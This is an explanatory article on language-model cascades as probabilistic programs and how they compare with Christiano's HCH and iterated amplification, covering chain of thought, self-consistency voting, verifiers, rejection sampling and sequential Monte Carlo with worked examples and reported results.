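# Language-Model Cascades as Probabilistic Programs, and How Far They Resemble HCH

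## What language-model programs and HCH are

A language model cascade is a computer program that draws some of its values, in the form of text, from a language model. *Language Model Cascades* (Dohan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gave this name to a family of techniques in which a program calls a language model several times, passes the text from one call to the next and ends with an answer. HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idea from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano proposed it in January 2016. In HCH, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would with the same machine's help.

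Language-model cascades and HCH can look identical on paper, with a question at the top, smaller questions underneath, and answers passing back up. But their origins are quite different. Cascades come from probabilistic programming, a field of computer science in which people write statistical models as programs. HCH began as an attempt to define what a person would conclude after thinking a matter through properly, and nobody can build it as defined.

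### Language models and sampling

A language model (LM) is a system that, given a text, defines a probability distribution over continuations of that text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some context x, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Probabilities for longer continuations follow by multiplication, as Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) set out in a later paper whose title also begins *Language Model Cascades*:

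p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Suppose the context is a question about a novel, and the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.5 as the first token of the answer. If it gives "Hardy" a probability of 0.8 after "Thomas", the answer begins "Thomas Hardy" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

A user writes a question Q into the prompt, the text given to the model, and the model produces an answer A. Dohan and colleagues write the distribution of that answer as p(A | Q, θ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. Sampling draws one answer at random from this distribution, so the same question can get different answers. A user who wants a fixed answer can look for the most probable one instead.

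Two common ways to shift the distribution towards good answers are few-shot prompting and fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples, D, into the prompt with the question and samples from p(A | Q, D, θ), without changing the parameters θ. Fine-tuning trains the model further on the examples, which replaces θ with new parameters θ′.

Sometimes the probabilities are more useful than a sample. Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, a programming tutorial from the non-profit research group Ought, asked a model whether 4 was a correct answer to "What is 2 + 2?" and read off the probability of "Yes", which was about 0.995. For the answer 5, it was about 0.001. But an answer can be probable under the model and still be false. Their basic question-answering program, which calls OpenAI's GPT-3 by default, gave 7,223,849,252 as the product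 of 578,921 and 12,312. The correct product is 7,127,675,352. The model's answer looked plausible and had the right number of digits, and a program that builds on such an answer inherits the mistake.

### Programs that sample and observe

Gordon, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programming*, define a probabilistic program as an ordinary program with two additions. It can draw values at random from distributions, and it can condition the values of its variables on observations. Two lines are enough to show both:

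```
c1, c2 = flip(), flip()
observe(c1 == "heads" or c2 == "heads")
```

The first line tosses two fair coins. Every run of the program leaves a trace, a record of its random choices. The four possible traces each have probability 1/4. The second line requires at least one coin to be heads, which rules out the trace with two tails. The other three have a total probability of 3/4, so dividing each 1/4 by 3/4 makes them sum to one and gives each a probability of 1/3.

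Versions of this standard teaching example appear in both *Measure Transformer Semantics for Bayesian Machine Learning* (2013) and *Debugging Machine Learning Tasks* (2016). In the 2013 paper's Bayesian reading, the fair tosses express someone's prior belief about the coins, the observation is the evidence, and the resulting distribution is what that person should believe afterwards. The chance that the first coin shows heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the program tossed that coin before the observation and did not change it afterwards, because conditioning reweights whole runs.

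A probabilistic program specifies its distribution only implicitly. Working out that distribution explicitly is called inference, and it is usually the hard part. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which runs the program repeatedly and discards any run that contradicts the observation. With the two coins, this discards a quarter of the runs. With twenty coins and the observation that all of them show heads, it would take about a million runs on average to get one it keeps.

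Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2012), in *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Inference in Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, point out that rejection sampling can be written as a procedure that draws a sample, checks it, and calls itself again if the check fails. This procedure samples from exactly the conditional distribution without an observe statement. However, it may call itself with the same inputs, so the answer to a call can depend on the answer to that same call. Simple caching, where a program stores the answer to each call and reuses it, then does not work. Stuhlmüller and Goodman instead write these dependencies as a system of equations and solve it.

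Dohan and colleagues define a cascade as a probabilistic program that includes string-valued random variables sampled from a language model. These variables are pieces of text, such as a question, a line of reasoning or an answer, whereas earlier probabilistic programs mostly used numbers. The program can contain loops and branches, and it can call itself.

The word "cascade" has a second, unrelated meaning in the same literature. In the sense used by Gupta and colleagues, a cascade is meant to save money by using a large model only on hard inputs. A small, cheap model receives each input first, and a deferral rule determines whether to keep its output or pass the input to the larger model. Their paper cites Dohan and colleagues in a list of work on such cascades, which has probably added to the confusion. A programmer could write the deferral scheme as a short probabilistic program with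 one branch, but the scheme does not break up questions and has no special connection with HCH. From here on, "cascade" always has Dohan and colleagues' meaning.

### HCH and iterated amplification

Christiano defined HCH in 2016 in terms of a person, Hugh, and a question-answering machine. The machine answers each question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since its last letter stands for HCH.

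Suppose someone asks Hugh whether his town should build a second bridge. He might ask the machine what the bridge would cost and how much traffic it would carry. The machine's answer on cost is the one Hugh would give if asked that question, and in working it out he could ask the machine about the price of steel. These calls form a tree, and each call is a node. The tree's depth is the number of levels of subquestions below the first question, which is two here.

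Christiano proposed HCH as a precise stand-in for a person's considered judgment. People who write about AI alignment often want to say that a system should do what its user would approve of on reflection, but that leaves open how long the user reflects, with what help, and whether the user is still the same person at the end. HCH defines the considered judgment of a person, Hugh, as whatever Hugh would say with unlimited access to copies of himself, each of whom works on a question for an ordinary stretch of time. Christiano proposed it tentatively, as the best specification he knew of and one with plenty of problems. He also sketched versions that someone could in principle build, in which a trained predictor replaces the perfect imitation.

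HCH also became the target of a training proposal, iterated amplification. Amplification means making an agent more capable by letting it call copies of itself. *Factored Cognition*, Ought's page about its main research project, explains it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, which is enough time to look up facts and do some calculation, but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of physics. The person can then delegate up to 100 tasks to copies. Each copy is just as able and also has 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each assistant has 100 assistants in turn, a second level adds up to 10,000 more copies, and a third adds up to a million.

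No one could run such a tree for long, so the proposal is to alternate amplification with distillation, in which developers train one fast model to reproduce the slower composite system's outputs. Copies of the fast model then replace the assistants, and the cycle repeats. If every distillation were faithful, each round would reproduce the answers of a deeper tree than the last with roughly the same amount of computation, and the answers would move towards those of HCH. It is doubtful that every distillation would be faithful, and errors in one round become part of what the next round imitates.

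Even with perfect training, whether the tree gives good answers depends on whether hard thinking can be split into small, mostly independent tasks. This research question is called factored cognition. Ought asks whether people can solve difficult problems through contributions from individuals "who don't know the big picture". If they cannot, HCH still has an exact definition, but it would be a poor stand-in for considered judgment, because a person who thinks for a month may reach conclusions that no arrangement of 15-minute sessions can reproduce.

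### How the two lines met in 2022

Andreas Stuhlmüller is the clearest link between the two lines of work. He took a doctorate in cognitive science at MIT and then worked in Noah Goodman's group at Stanford. Elicit's *Our team* lists him as a former postdoctoral researcher there and a co-creator of WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic models. His 2012 paper with Goodman, on programs that call themselves, dates from this period. He later cofounded Ought, which explored factored cognition as an approach to "scalable AI alignment", according to his biography in Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*.

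Stuhlmüller led Ought's work on factored cognition and presented it publicly in May 2018, when Christiano sat on the group's board. Ought's early tools were for people to use. One, Patchwork, was a command-line program for breaking questions into subquestions, and Ought meant it to become the basis of a web application with many users and some automation. Ought was still interested in machine learning from the start. It reasoned that a model can learn to imitate deliberation only from a record of people deliberating in explicit, narrow steps.

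The cascades paper appeared in July 2022 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Dohan and colleagues thank Stuhlmüller and ten other people for helpful discussions, but don't say what they discussed. **The paper does not name HCH**, and its reference list contains no work on amplification or factored cognition. Its closest link to Christiano's research is a sentence on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. Dohan and colleagues mention the proposal because it suggests making a system's hidden variables explicit, as a cascade does with intermediate text.

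Two months later, in September 2022, Ought released its Primer with a Python library for writing and inspecting programs of this kind. In the Primer, Stuhlmüller and colleagues define amplification as the idea that agents can make subcalls to copies of themselves. They implement it as a short recursive program that calls GPT-3 and has a setting for recursion depth. The language model takes the role that Christiano gave to Hugh. The Primer cites a 2018 paper on amplification by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, but it doesn't mention HCH or cascades by name.

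*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), an Ought paper co-authored by Stuhlmüller, lists the cascades paper and the Primer in adjacent rows of a survey table. The text describes cascades as probabilistic programs that compose LMs, then describes the Primer as a tutorial on compositional LM programs, including recursive question-answering. This shows that people at Ought saw the two as related work on the same kind of program, but that is not a claim that cascades implement HCH. A comparison has to rest on the definitions of cascades and HCH, with Ought's programs as the best available example of something in between.

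Cascades and HCH can be compared on five main points. A cascade can condition on an observed result, which the definition of HCH does not include. In HCH, the person at each node chooses the decomposition (the subquestions and how to combine their answers), whereas in a cascade the programmer or the model may choose it. Every node in HCH is a copy of one particular person, while a node in a cascade is a call to a language model with some prompt. Both constructions allow a call to lead to further calls of the same kind, which raises the question of when the calls stop and whether they settle on a definite answer. Researchers have also proposed ways to train models on the output of each, but the training plays a different role in each.

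## How a cascade defines a distribution over strings

Dohan and colleagues write a cascade as an ordinary Python function with one extra ingredient, a call named S that stands for a piece of text from a language model. The first argument of S names the random variable. Any further arguments are text for the model to see, such as the question or an earlier line of reasoning. S turns them into a prompt, adds whatever solved examples the user has supplied, and samples from the model until it meets a stopping criterion. The smallest cascade that answers a question has two of these calls:

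```
def answer_directly():
    question = yield S("question")
    answer = yield S("answer", question=question)
    return answer
```

As written, the first line has the model make up a question. To ask a real one, the user marks the variable "question" as observed and gives its value when running the program. The second call then receives the user's text. Fixing the question doesn't affect any earlier random choices, because there are none. Fixing a later variable takes more work, because the strings before it then have to fit the fixed value.

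### How a run leaves a trace

The standard Python keyword `yield` pauses a function, passes a value to the code running it, and waits for that code to send something back. In a cascade, the function passes out a description of a distribution, such as "an answer to this question", and receives a string. The function itself never samples anything, so the same program can serve several purposes. Different code can run it to fetch a fresh string from the model at every pause, pass in a string that the user already has, or compute the probability of a given string.

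This design comes from earlier probabilistic programming languages. Dohan and colleagues cite, among others, *Composable Effects for Flexible and Accelerated Probabilistic Programming in NumPyro* (Phan, Pradhan and Jankowiak, 2019), which describes a language built around effect handlers. These are pieces of code that intercept each sampling statement and can change what it does. According to a NumPyro tutorial, each sampling statement creates a record with the variable's name, its distribution, an empty slot for its value and a flag for whether the value is observed. Every active handler can read the record or fill in the slot. If the slot is still empty after that, NumPyro draws a value from the distribution. A tracing handler then stores the completed record under the variable's name.

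The stored records make up the trace. For the two-call program, the trace holds one string under "question" and one under "answer". Moore and Gorinova point out in *Effect Handling for Composable Program Transformations in Edward2* (2018) that a similar handler can add up the log-probabilities of the values as the program runs. For a cascade, this sum is the log-probability of the whole trace, because the trace's probability is the product of the probabilities of its strings.

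Forward sampling runs the program from top to bottom, drawing each string given the earlier ones. It produces each trace with exactly the probability the program assigns to it, so anyone who can call the model can sample from the distribution.

### Adding a thought

Language models often solve multi-step problems more accurately when they write out their reasoning before the answer, a technique known as chain of thought. As a cascade, it takes one more line:

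```
def think_then_answer():
    question = yield S("question")
    thought = yield S("thought", question=question)
    answer = yield S("answer", question=question, thought=thought)
    return answer
```

For a given question Q, the program draws a thought T and then an answer A that depends on both. The probability of getting a particular pair is

p(A, T | Q) = p(T | Q) · p(A | Q, T)

The user usually wants the answer and does not mind which thought came before it. In statistical terms the thought is a latent variable, one that the model needs but nobody observes. To get the probability of an answer regardless of the thought, one adds up all the ways of reaching it:

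p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q)

Here is an invented example. Ana buys 4 packs of 3 pens and gets one more pack free. How many pens does she take home? The right answer is 15. Suppose the model can produce only three thoughts, with these made-up probabilities:

| Thought | Probability of thought | Usual answer | Probability of that answer after the thought | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "She buys 4 packs of 3." | 0.4 | 12 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
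| "She takes home 5 packs of 3." | 0.3 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| "4 packs hold 12 pens, and the free pack adds 3." | 0.3 | 15 | 0.7 | 0.21 |

The remaining 0.19 goes to slips that end in some other number. The most likely thought leaves out the free pack and leads to "12", which has a total probability of 0.36. But "15" is a more likely answer, with 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, even though each of the two thoughts that lead to it is less likely than the thought that leaves out the free pack.

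With a real model nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible thought strings. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^225 possible strings of 50 tokens. Any single term is easy to compute, since the model gives the probability of a thought token by token and then the probability of the answer after it. Almost all the terms are negligible, but there is no general way to find the ones that are not without searching. Caching and equation-solving work for some recursive programs but do not help much here, because each token can depend on everything before it and partial results rarely recur.

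*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper that Dohan co-wrote, simplifies the formula, though the sum is no shorter. It mostly treats the answer as part of the reasoning text, so a program can extract it from the last line. The probability of an answer given a thought is then either 1 or 0, and p(A | Q) is the total probability of all the thoughts that end in A.

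### One best thought or many sampled ones

According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common approximation in 2022 was to look for the most probable thought and use it in place of the whole sum. This was usually done with beam search, which builds a text token by token and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at each step. Greedy decoding, the version that uses the least compute, keeps only one. Neither method is guaranteed to find the most probable thought.

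Even a perfect search would go wrong in the pen example. It would return the first thought and then the wrong answer, "12", giving it a probability of 0.9 instead of the true 0.36. A correct line of reasoning can have many wordings that share its probability, so the search can pick a less likely approach that has one favoured wording.

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed self-consistency, a method that samples many runs of the chain-of-thought program, discards the thoughts and returns the most common answer. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo method, which estimates a quantity by random sampling. The share of runs that end in "15" estimates p("15" | Q), so the most common answer is an estimate of the most probable one.

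On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with 40 samples. One of the problems is to find the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding gave 40 miles, while two sampled thoughts reached the correct answer, 25 miles, by different reasoning.

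Wang and colleagues tested a smaller model, UL2-20B, on algebra questions. Accuracy rose from 19.7% to 25.3% when they sampled 10 paths instead of 1, but fell from 23.6% to 16.1% when they searched harder for one best output by widening the beam from 1 to 10. They attributed the advantage of sampling to the diversity of the paths. This fits the pen example, where the right answer wins only because two different thoughts contribute to it.

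They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the sampled text, which lowered PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K to 59.9%. The formula for p(A | Q) weights each thought by its probability once, and sampling already does this because likely thoughts turn up more often. The extra weight counts their probability a second time. In the pen example, this would reverse the result, with "12" scoring 0.36² ≈ 0.13 per sample on average and "15" scoring 0.24² + 0.21² ≈ 0.10.

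Most of the experiments did not sample from p(T | Q) exactly. For PaLM, Wang and colleagues drew only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, at a temperature of 0.7. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a lower one favours tokens that were already likely. The vote therefore estimates the most probable answer under a distribution somewhat more concentrated than the model's own.

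How many samples a vote needs depends mostly on the margin γ, the gap in probability between the top two answers. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) includes a proof that, with K independent samples and N possible answers, the vote returns the most probable answer with a probability of at least

1 − (N − 1) · e^(−Kγ²/2)

In the pen example, γ is 0.09. If all the slips end in the same number, there are three possible answers, and the formula guarantees a 95% chance of "15" from about 910 samples. This guarantee is cautious. A normal approximation suggests that about 280 samples would be enough, and that a vote over 40 would return "15" about 70% of the time. Larger margins need far fewer samples, and Wang and colleagues suggest that 5 or 10 give most of the gain in practice.

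More samples bring the vote closer to the model's most probable answer, which may not be the correct one. If the right answer to the pen question were 12, a single sample would be right 36% of the time, but a vote over thousands of samples would almost always be wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting reduced small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it covers. Agreement among a few samples also didn't show which problems would benefit from a vote. Wang and colleagues had found that agreement correlates closely with accuracy on GSM8K. The two findings are compatible because agreement can show that an answer is probably right without showing whether more votes would improve it.

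Voting also works only if a program can group matching answers. Dohan and colleagues note that this is practical because most standard benchmarks have answers of a couple of words. If Hugh's town asked for a reasoned opinion on the second bridge, every sample would probably be different, and no answer would get two votes unless someone defined which opinions count as the same.

### A loop of random length

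Chain of thought always draws the same variables in the same order, but DeepMind's selection-inference method needs a loop. It starts with a list of facts and a question, and splits each step of reasoning into two model calls (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022, *Selection-Inference*). The selection call picks the facts that seem useful for the question. The inference call sees only those facts, without the question, and derives a new fact from them. The program adds the new fact to the list and repeats.

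In one of their examples, the question is what colour Greg is. The facts include that Greg is a lion, that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white. The first step selects the two facts about Brian and infers that lions are white. The second combines this rule with the fact that Greg is a lion and infers that Greg is white.

On ten logical reasoning tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 58.75% with this method, against 41.32% with chain of thought and 2.94% when it answered directly. A model 40 times larger reached 44.03% with chain of thought. These programs ran for a fixed number of steps, and Creswell and colleagues deferred the question of when to stop.

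Dohan and colleagues let the language model end the loop. Slightly adapted, their program looks like this:

```
def select_and_infer(max_steps=5):
    facts = yield S("facts")
    question = yield S("question", facts=facts)
    derived = []
    for i in range(max_steps):
        chosen = yield S(f"selection {i}", facts=facts + derived,
                         question=question)
        new = yield S(f"inference {i}", facts=chosen)
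        derived.append(new)
        stop = yield S(f"stop {i}", question=question, derived=derived)
        if stop == "yes":
            break
    return (yield S("answer", question=question, derived=derived))
```

The printed listing omits `yield` before the stop call. This must be a slip, since without it the function would never receive the model's reply. The names are numbered so that the trace can distinguish strings from different passes.

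Given the facts and the question, a run that stops after one pass draws four strings, and a run that goes through all five passes draws sixteen. Because the number of random variables is random, no fixed diagram of variables and arrows describes every run. The program still defines a distribution over answers, but the probability of an answer is now a sum over traces of different lengths. A program that imitated HCH would also need to let the number of variables vary, because Hugh may ask two subquestions or twenty.

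Small changes to the calls can also remove properties of the original method. Creswell and colleagues found that the model often made up facts when it wrote its selections freely, so they had it score the existing facts and took the one with the highest score. The cascade samples the selection as free text, which means it can again include invented facts. In the original method, the last inference is the answer, and the model cannot skip the reasoning because the inference call never sees the question. The cascade ends with a separate answer call that does see the question, so the model could ignore the derived facts and answer from memory.

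The loop ends early only if the model's reply is exactly "yes", so a reply of "Yes." would keep it going. If the model never replies "yes", the cascade still produces an answer after the fifth pass. Later frameworks address such formatting problems. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (Lin, Peng and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats a whole workflow of model calls as a typed probabilistic program, where values have to fit declared formats.

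Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, dealt with that last case a month after the cascades paper. They trained a separate "halter" model to judge after each step whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. If the halter has not approved an answer by the step limit, the system returns "Unknown". On the questions the system did answer, its accuracy was almost perfect for a set of logic puzzles and 83.7% to 87.5% for two versions of a science test.

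### The Twenty Questions experiment

Dohan and colleagues report only one experiment of their own, on a version of the game Twenty Questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. Google's LaMDA model, with 137 billion parameters, played both sides. One player, Alice, has a secret concept such as "apple", and the other, Bob, must find it by asking yes-or-no questions. The program starts each of Bob's turns with the words "Is the concept" and lets the model complete the question. If Alice's reply contains the secret word, the program replaces it with the word "concept". A run succeeds when the secret word appears in one of Bob's questions. It fails if Bob writes something that is not a question or does not find the word within ten questions, rather than the usual twenty.

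The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts at a temperature of 1.0, 2,000 in total. They report that the model solved 29% of the tasks, but the appendix lists 11 solved concepts, which is 27.5% of 40. No whole number of concepts out of 40 gives 29%. Eleven out of 38 would, so two concepts may have dropped out of the count, but the researchers don't explain the difference. They also don't say how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. If one was enough, the figure is a generous measure of how well the model plays.

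The sample conversations raise further doubts. In the one about "love", Bob's fifth question is whether the concept is abstract, "such as love or happiness". The program counts this as a success because the word appears, although Bob was asking about a category. In a failed game about "television", Alice agrees that the concept is a game, and Bob then spends several questions on board games and cards. Alice's answers can therefore cause a failure as much as Bob's questions can. The appendix describes the solved concepts as the least abstract, but they include "love" and "beauty", while the failures include "television", "coat" and "train".

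The stated goal was to infer which questions Bob should ask to find the concept as quickly as possible. In a cascade, that means conditioning on an early success and inferring which questions tend to precede it. The experiment instead sampled conversations forwards, discarded the malformed ones and counted the successes, which a programmer could do with a plain loop around a language model. It included no comparison with another method, so it shows that such a program runs, but not that writing it as a probabilistic program improves the play.

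"Language Model Cascades" is a position paper, and its main contribution is a common notation for methods that other researchers had already tested separately. Dohan and colleagues did not run chain of thought, selection-inference or their other examples as cascades and report the accuracy. They state that they evaluated no inference method beyond rejection sampling, and they leave fine-tuning and the automatic search for better programs to future work. The project's website mentions more advanced inference methods that the framework should make easy to use, but the paper has no results for them. They describe efficient inference as the core technical challenge, since most standard methods were developed for numbers and it was unclear how well they would work on strings.

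## Conditioning a cascade on an observed result

In chain of thought and selection-inference, each string depends only on the strings before it, so a programmer could get the same answers from an ordinary loop around a language model. Such a loop lacks conditioning, which lets a user fix the value of a later variable, such as the result of a check, and infer which earlier strings probably led to it.

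Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* that the chain-of-thought examples in the cascades paper make little use of conditioning. They typically contain no observation that constrains the unknown strings, so forward sampling is enough. The clearest exception is the verifier model, where the program observes a favourable verdict on its own reasoning.

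### The verifier model

Dohan and colleagues take the idea of a verifier from Karl Cobbe and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that a separate model should filter solutions to reasoning problems. In a cascade, the verdict on each step is one more random variable, and the program marks it as observed:

```
def think_and_check(steps=3):
    question = yield S("question")
    thoughts = []
    for t in range(steps):
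        new = yield S(f"thought {t}", question=question,
                      thoughts=thoughts)
        thoughts.append(new)
        yield S(f"verdict {t}", question=question,
                thoughts=thoughts, obs="correct")
    return (yield S("answer", question=question, thoughts=thoughts))
```

The `obs` argument fixes the verdict to "correct". Each run then counts in proportion to the probability that the verifier would have given that verdict. If Vₜ = 1 stands for a favourable verdict on step t, the answers to a question Q after N steps have the distribution

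p(A | Q, V₁ = … = V_N = 1) ∝ Σ_{T₁…T_N} [ Π_{t=1…N} p(Tₜ | T₁…Tₜ₋₁, Q) · p(Vₜ = 1 | T₁…Tₜ, Q) ] · p(A | T₁…T_N, Q)

This is the sum over latent thoughts with one extra factor per step, the probability that the step passes. The ∝ sign means the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total over all answers.

In the invented example of Ana's pens with a single step, suppose the verifier passes the thought that leaves out the free pack with probability 0.1, and each of the two correct thoughts with probability 0.8. A run then passes with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Conditioning on a pass lowers the probability of the wrong answer, "12", from 0.36 to 0.36 × 0.1 / 0.52 ≈ 0.07, and raises that of "15" from 0.45 to 0.45 × 0.8 / 0.52 ≈ 0.69. The total probability of the remaining slips rises slightly, from 0.19 to 0.24, because the verdict in this formula depends on the thoughts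 and not on the final answer, so a slip after a correct thought doesn't make a run less likely to pass.

Dohan and colleagues also suggest using a verifier more simply, by generating K samples, scoring each one and returning the highest-scoring answer. This is a form of best-of-N sampling. It differs from conditioning, which combines the verifier's score with how likely the model was to produce the answer. In best-of-N sampling, the model's probabilities affect only which answers appear among the samples, and they matter less as K grows.

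### Rejection sampling and its cost

Rejection sampling draws the verdicts as well and keeps only the runs in which they are all favourable. In the pen example, it keeps 52% of runs. As with the coins, each extra check multiplies the number of runs needed, so ten steps that each pass half the time need 1,024 runs on average for each one kept. Stopping at the first bad verdict makes the failed runs shorter but doesn't change how many there are.

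Importance sampling wastes less computation. It finishes every run, multiplies each run's verifier probabilities to get its weight, and picks one run with probability proportional to its weight. For long chains, though, one or two runs often get nearly all the weight, and the others contribute almost nothing.

Some of the samples can also be drawn without further model calls. Garg, Geh and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Programs of Thought*, have a model solve a maths problem by writing a short program, and then treat the digits and operators in that program as random variables. They draw new variants of the program using the probabilities that the model already computed. On GSM8K, adding five variants to each model sample raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 percentage points, and 8 model samples with variants matched 20 without. The variants only approximate the model's distribution, because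 the method changes a digit without resampling the text after it.

A programmer might also try to avoid failures by forbidding bad tokens as they come up, but this can leave the model with no good way to continue. In an example from Lew and colleagues, a model had to continue "The Fed says" without using any word of more than five letters. With a filter on each token, it wrote about a 30-year fixed "mortg". The fragment was within the limit, but finishing the word would have broken it. Conditioning on the rule makes the model less likely to start such a phrase.

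### Sequential Monte Carlo

Dohan and colleagues saw some hope in particle-based inference, a family of methods that work on many partial runs at once. Lew and colleagues built a library for it, LLaMPPL, which runs probabilistic programs on Meta's LLaMA models. Its algorithm is a version of sequential Monte Carlo (SMC). The partial texts are called particles, and SMC repeats three steps until all of them are complete:

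1. **Extend.** The model adds a token, a word or a line to each particle.
2. **Weight.** The program multiplies each particle's weight by a score for the new piece of text.
3. **Resample.** The program draws a new set of particles from the old ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising texts get copied, and poor ones tend to disappear.

Suppose four particles have equal weights, and a verifier scores their next steps 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The scores add up to 1.2, so the first particle now has 75% of the weight. Resampling gives it three of the four places on average. All four weights then become equal again, and the copies can continue in different ways. Rejection sampling would have used as much computation to finish each weak text as to finish the strong one.

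Many implementations resample only when the weights have become too uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) also uses. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared normalized weights. Here it is 1 / (0.75² + 3 × 0.083²) ≈ 1.7, so the four particles are equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted ones.

A LLaMPPL program describes one step of this process, and its observations become the scores. A `condition` statement multiplies the weight by 1 if a rule holds and by 0 if it doesn't. An `observe` statement inserts a given piece of text and multiplies the weight by the probability the model assigned to it. The program can still filter tokens if it corrects the weight afterwards. If the permitted tokens had 1% of the model's probability after "mortg", the particle's weight would be multiplied by 0.01, and resampling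 would probably remove the particle.

SMC takes about as much computation as beam search, and Lew and colleagues borrow from beam search when they resample, by extending several copies of each particle and then keeping a set without duplicates. But beam search looks for the most probable completion. With a wide beam, it completed "The Fed says" with the single word "no". LLaMA-7B gives that ending a probability of only about 1 in 125,000, but every particular longer ending is even less likely. Adding particles instead brings SMC closer to the model's true distribution given the rule.

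### Results from 2025 and 2026

Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Steering Language Models*, compared these methods on the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The task was to write sentences under awkward constraints, such as an exact number of characters or set words in set positions. GPT-4o wrote the programs that steered the small model. With a budget of 32 samples or particles, the results were:

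| Method | Share of valid sentences | Coherence (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 9.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 11% | 8.61 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.71 |
| Importance sampling | 87% | 5.30 |

The gap between 11% and 81% overstates the benefit of resampling. The programs for SMC and importance sampling could force a required word into a sentence while the model was writing it, whereas rejection sampling could only check finished sentences. Importance sampling, which never resamples, produced valid sentences slightly more often than SMC. Making the small model's sentences valid also made them clumsier, according to coherence scores from GPT-4o-mini.

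For reasoning problems, the scores usually come from a process reward model, a model trained to judge partial solutions. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, used one to steer a small Qwen model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. They ran SMC with 32 particles and best-of-N with 32 samples, each 100 times per problem. SMC was at least as accurate as best-of-N on the vast majority of the problems, so its advantage was not due to a few of them.

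Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling for Quality*, report accuracies for the larger Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, on the programming test HumanEval and on GPQA, a set of hard science questions:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC, after Lew and colleagues | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
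| SMC with lookahead | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |

The method in the last row adds two features to the one above it. After resampling, it proposes replacements for weak duplicates, and it decides whether to accept them by having the model continue each text a little way and scoring the result. The comparison doesn't show how much each feature contributes. The HumanEval figures also depend on an unusually good verifier, since the reward came from running unit tests, and unit tests also determine whether a program counts as correct.

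### Scoring unfinished work

The lookahead addresses a general weakness of SMC, which has to judge texts before they are finished. The ideal score for a partial text is the average final score over all the ways the model might continue it. For a maths problem with a right answer, this is the probability that the model will reach that answer. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that this score is generally intractable, so people have to design a substitute by hand or train one.

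The longer the chain, the better the substitute has to be. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure its quality by comparing the score of each partial text with the average score one step later. With ideal scores the two would be equal. If they can differ by a factor of up to 1 + ε, then in the worst case any method that samples accurately needs time that grows at least like (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where T is the number of steps. With 30 steps, this expression is about 3,300 for ε = 0.5 and about 2 for ε = 1/30. Zhu and Lu prove that SMC needs only polynomial time when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so a chain twice as long needs scores about twice as precise.

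Golowich and colleagues prove that, even when every partial score is perfect, standard SMC can need a number of particles that grows with the square root of the text's length, because whether a particle is kept at each resampling depends on the other particles. Their modified version avoids this by accepting or rejecting each extension independently.

### Exact queries with Copper

SMC is approximate because summing over every possible string is infeasible. *CoTs as Tractable Probabilistic Programs* (Richardson, Feng et al., 2026) introduces Copper, a small language that avoids this problem by starting from reasoning a model has already written. Each step becomes a true-or-false variable, and a handful of these has few enough combinations for an exact calculation.

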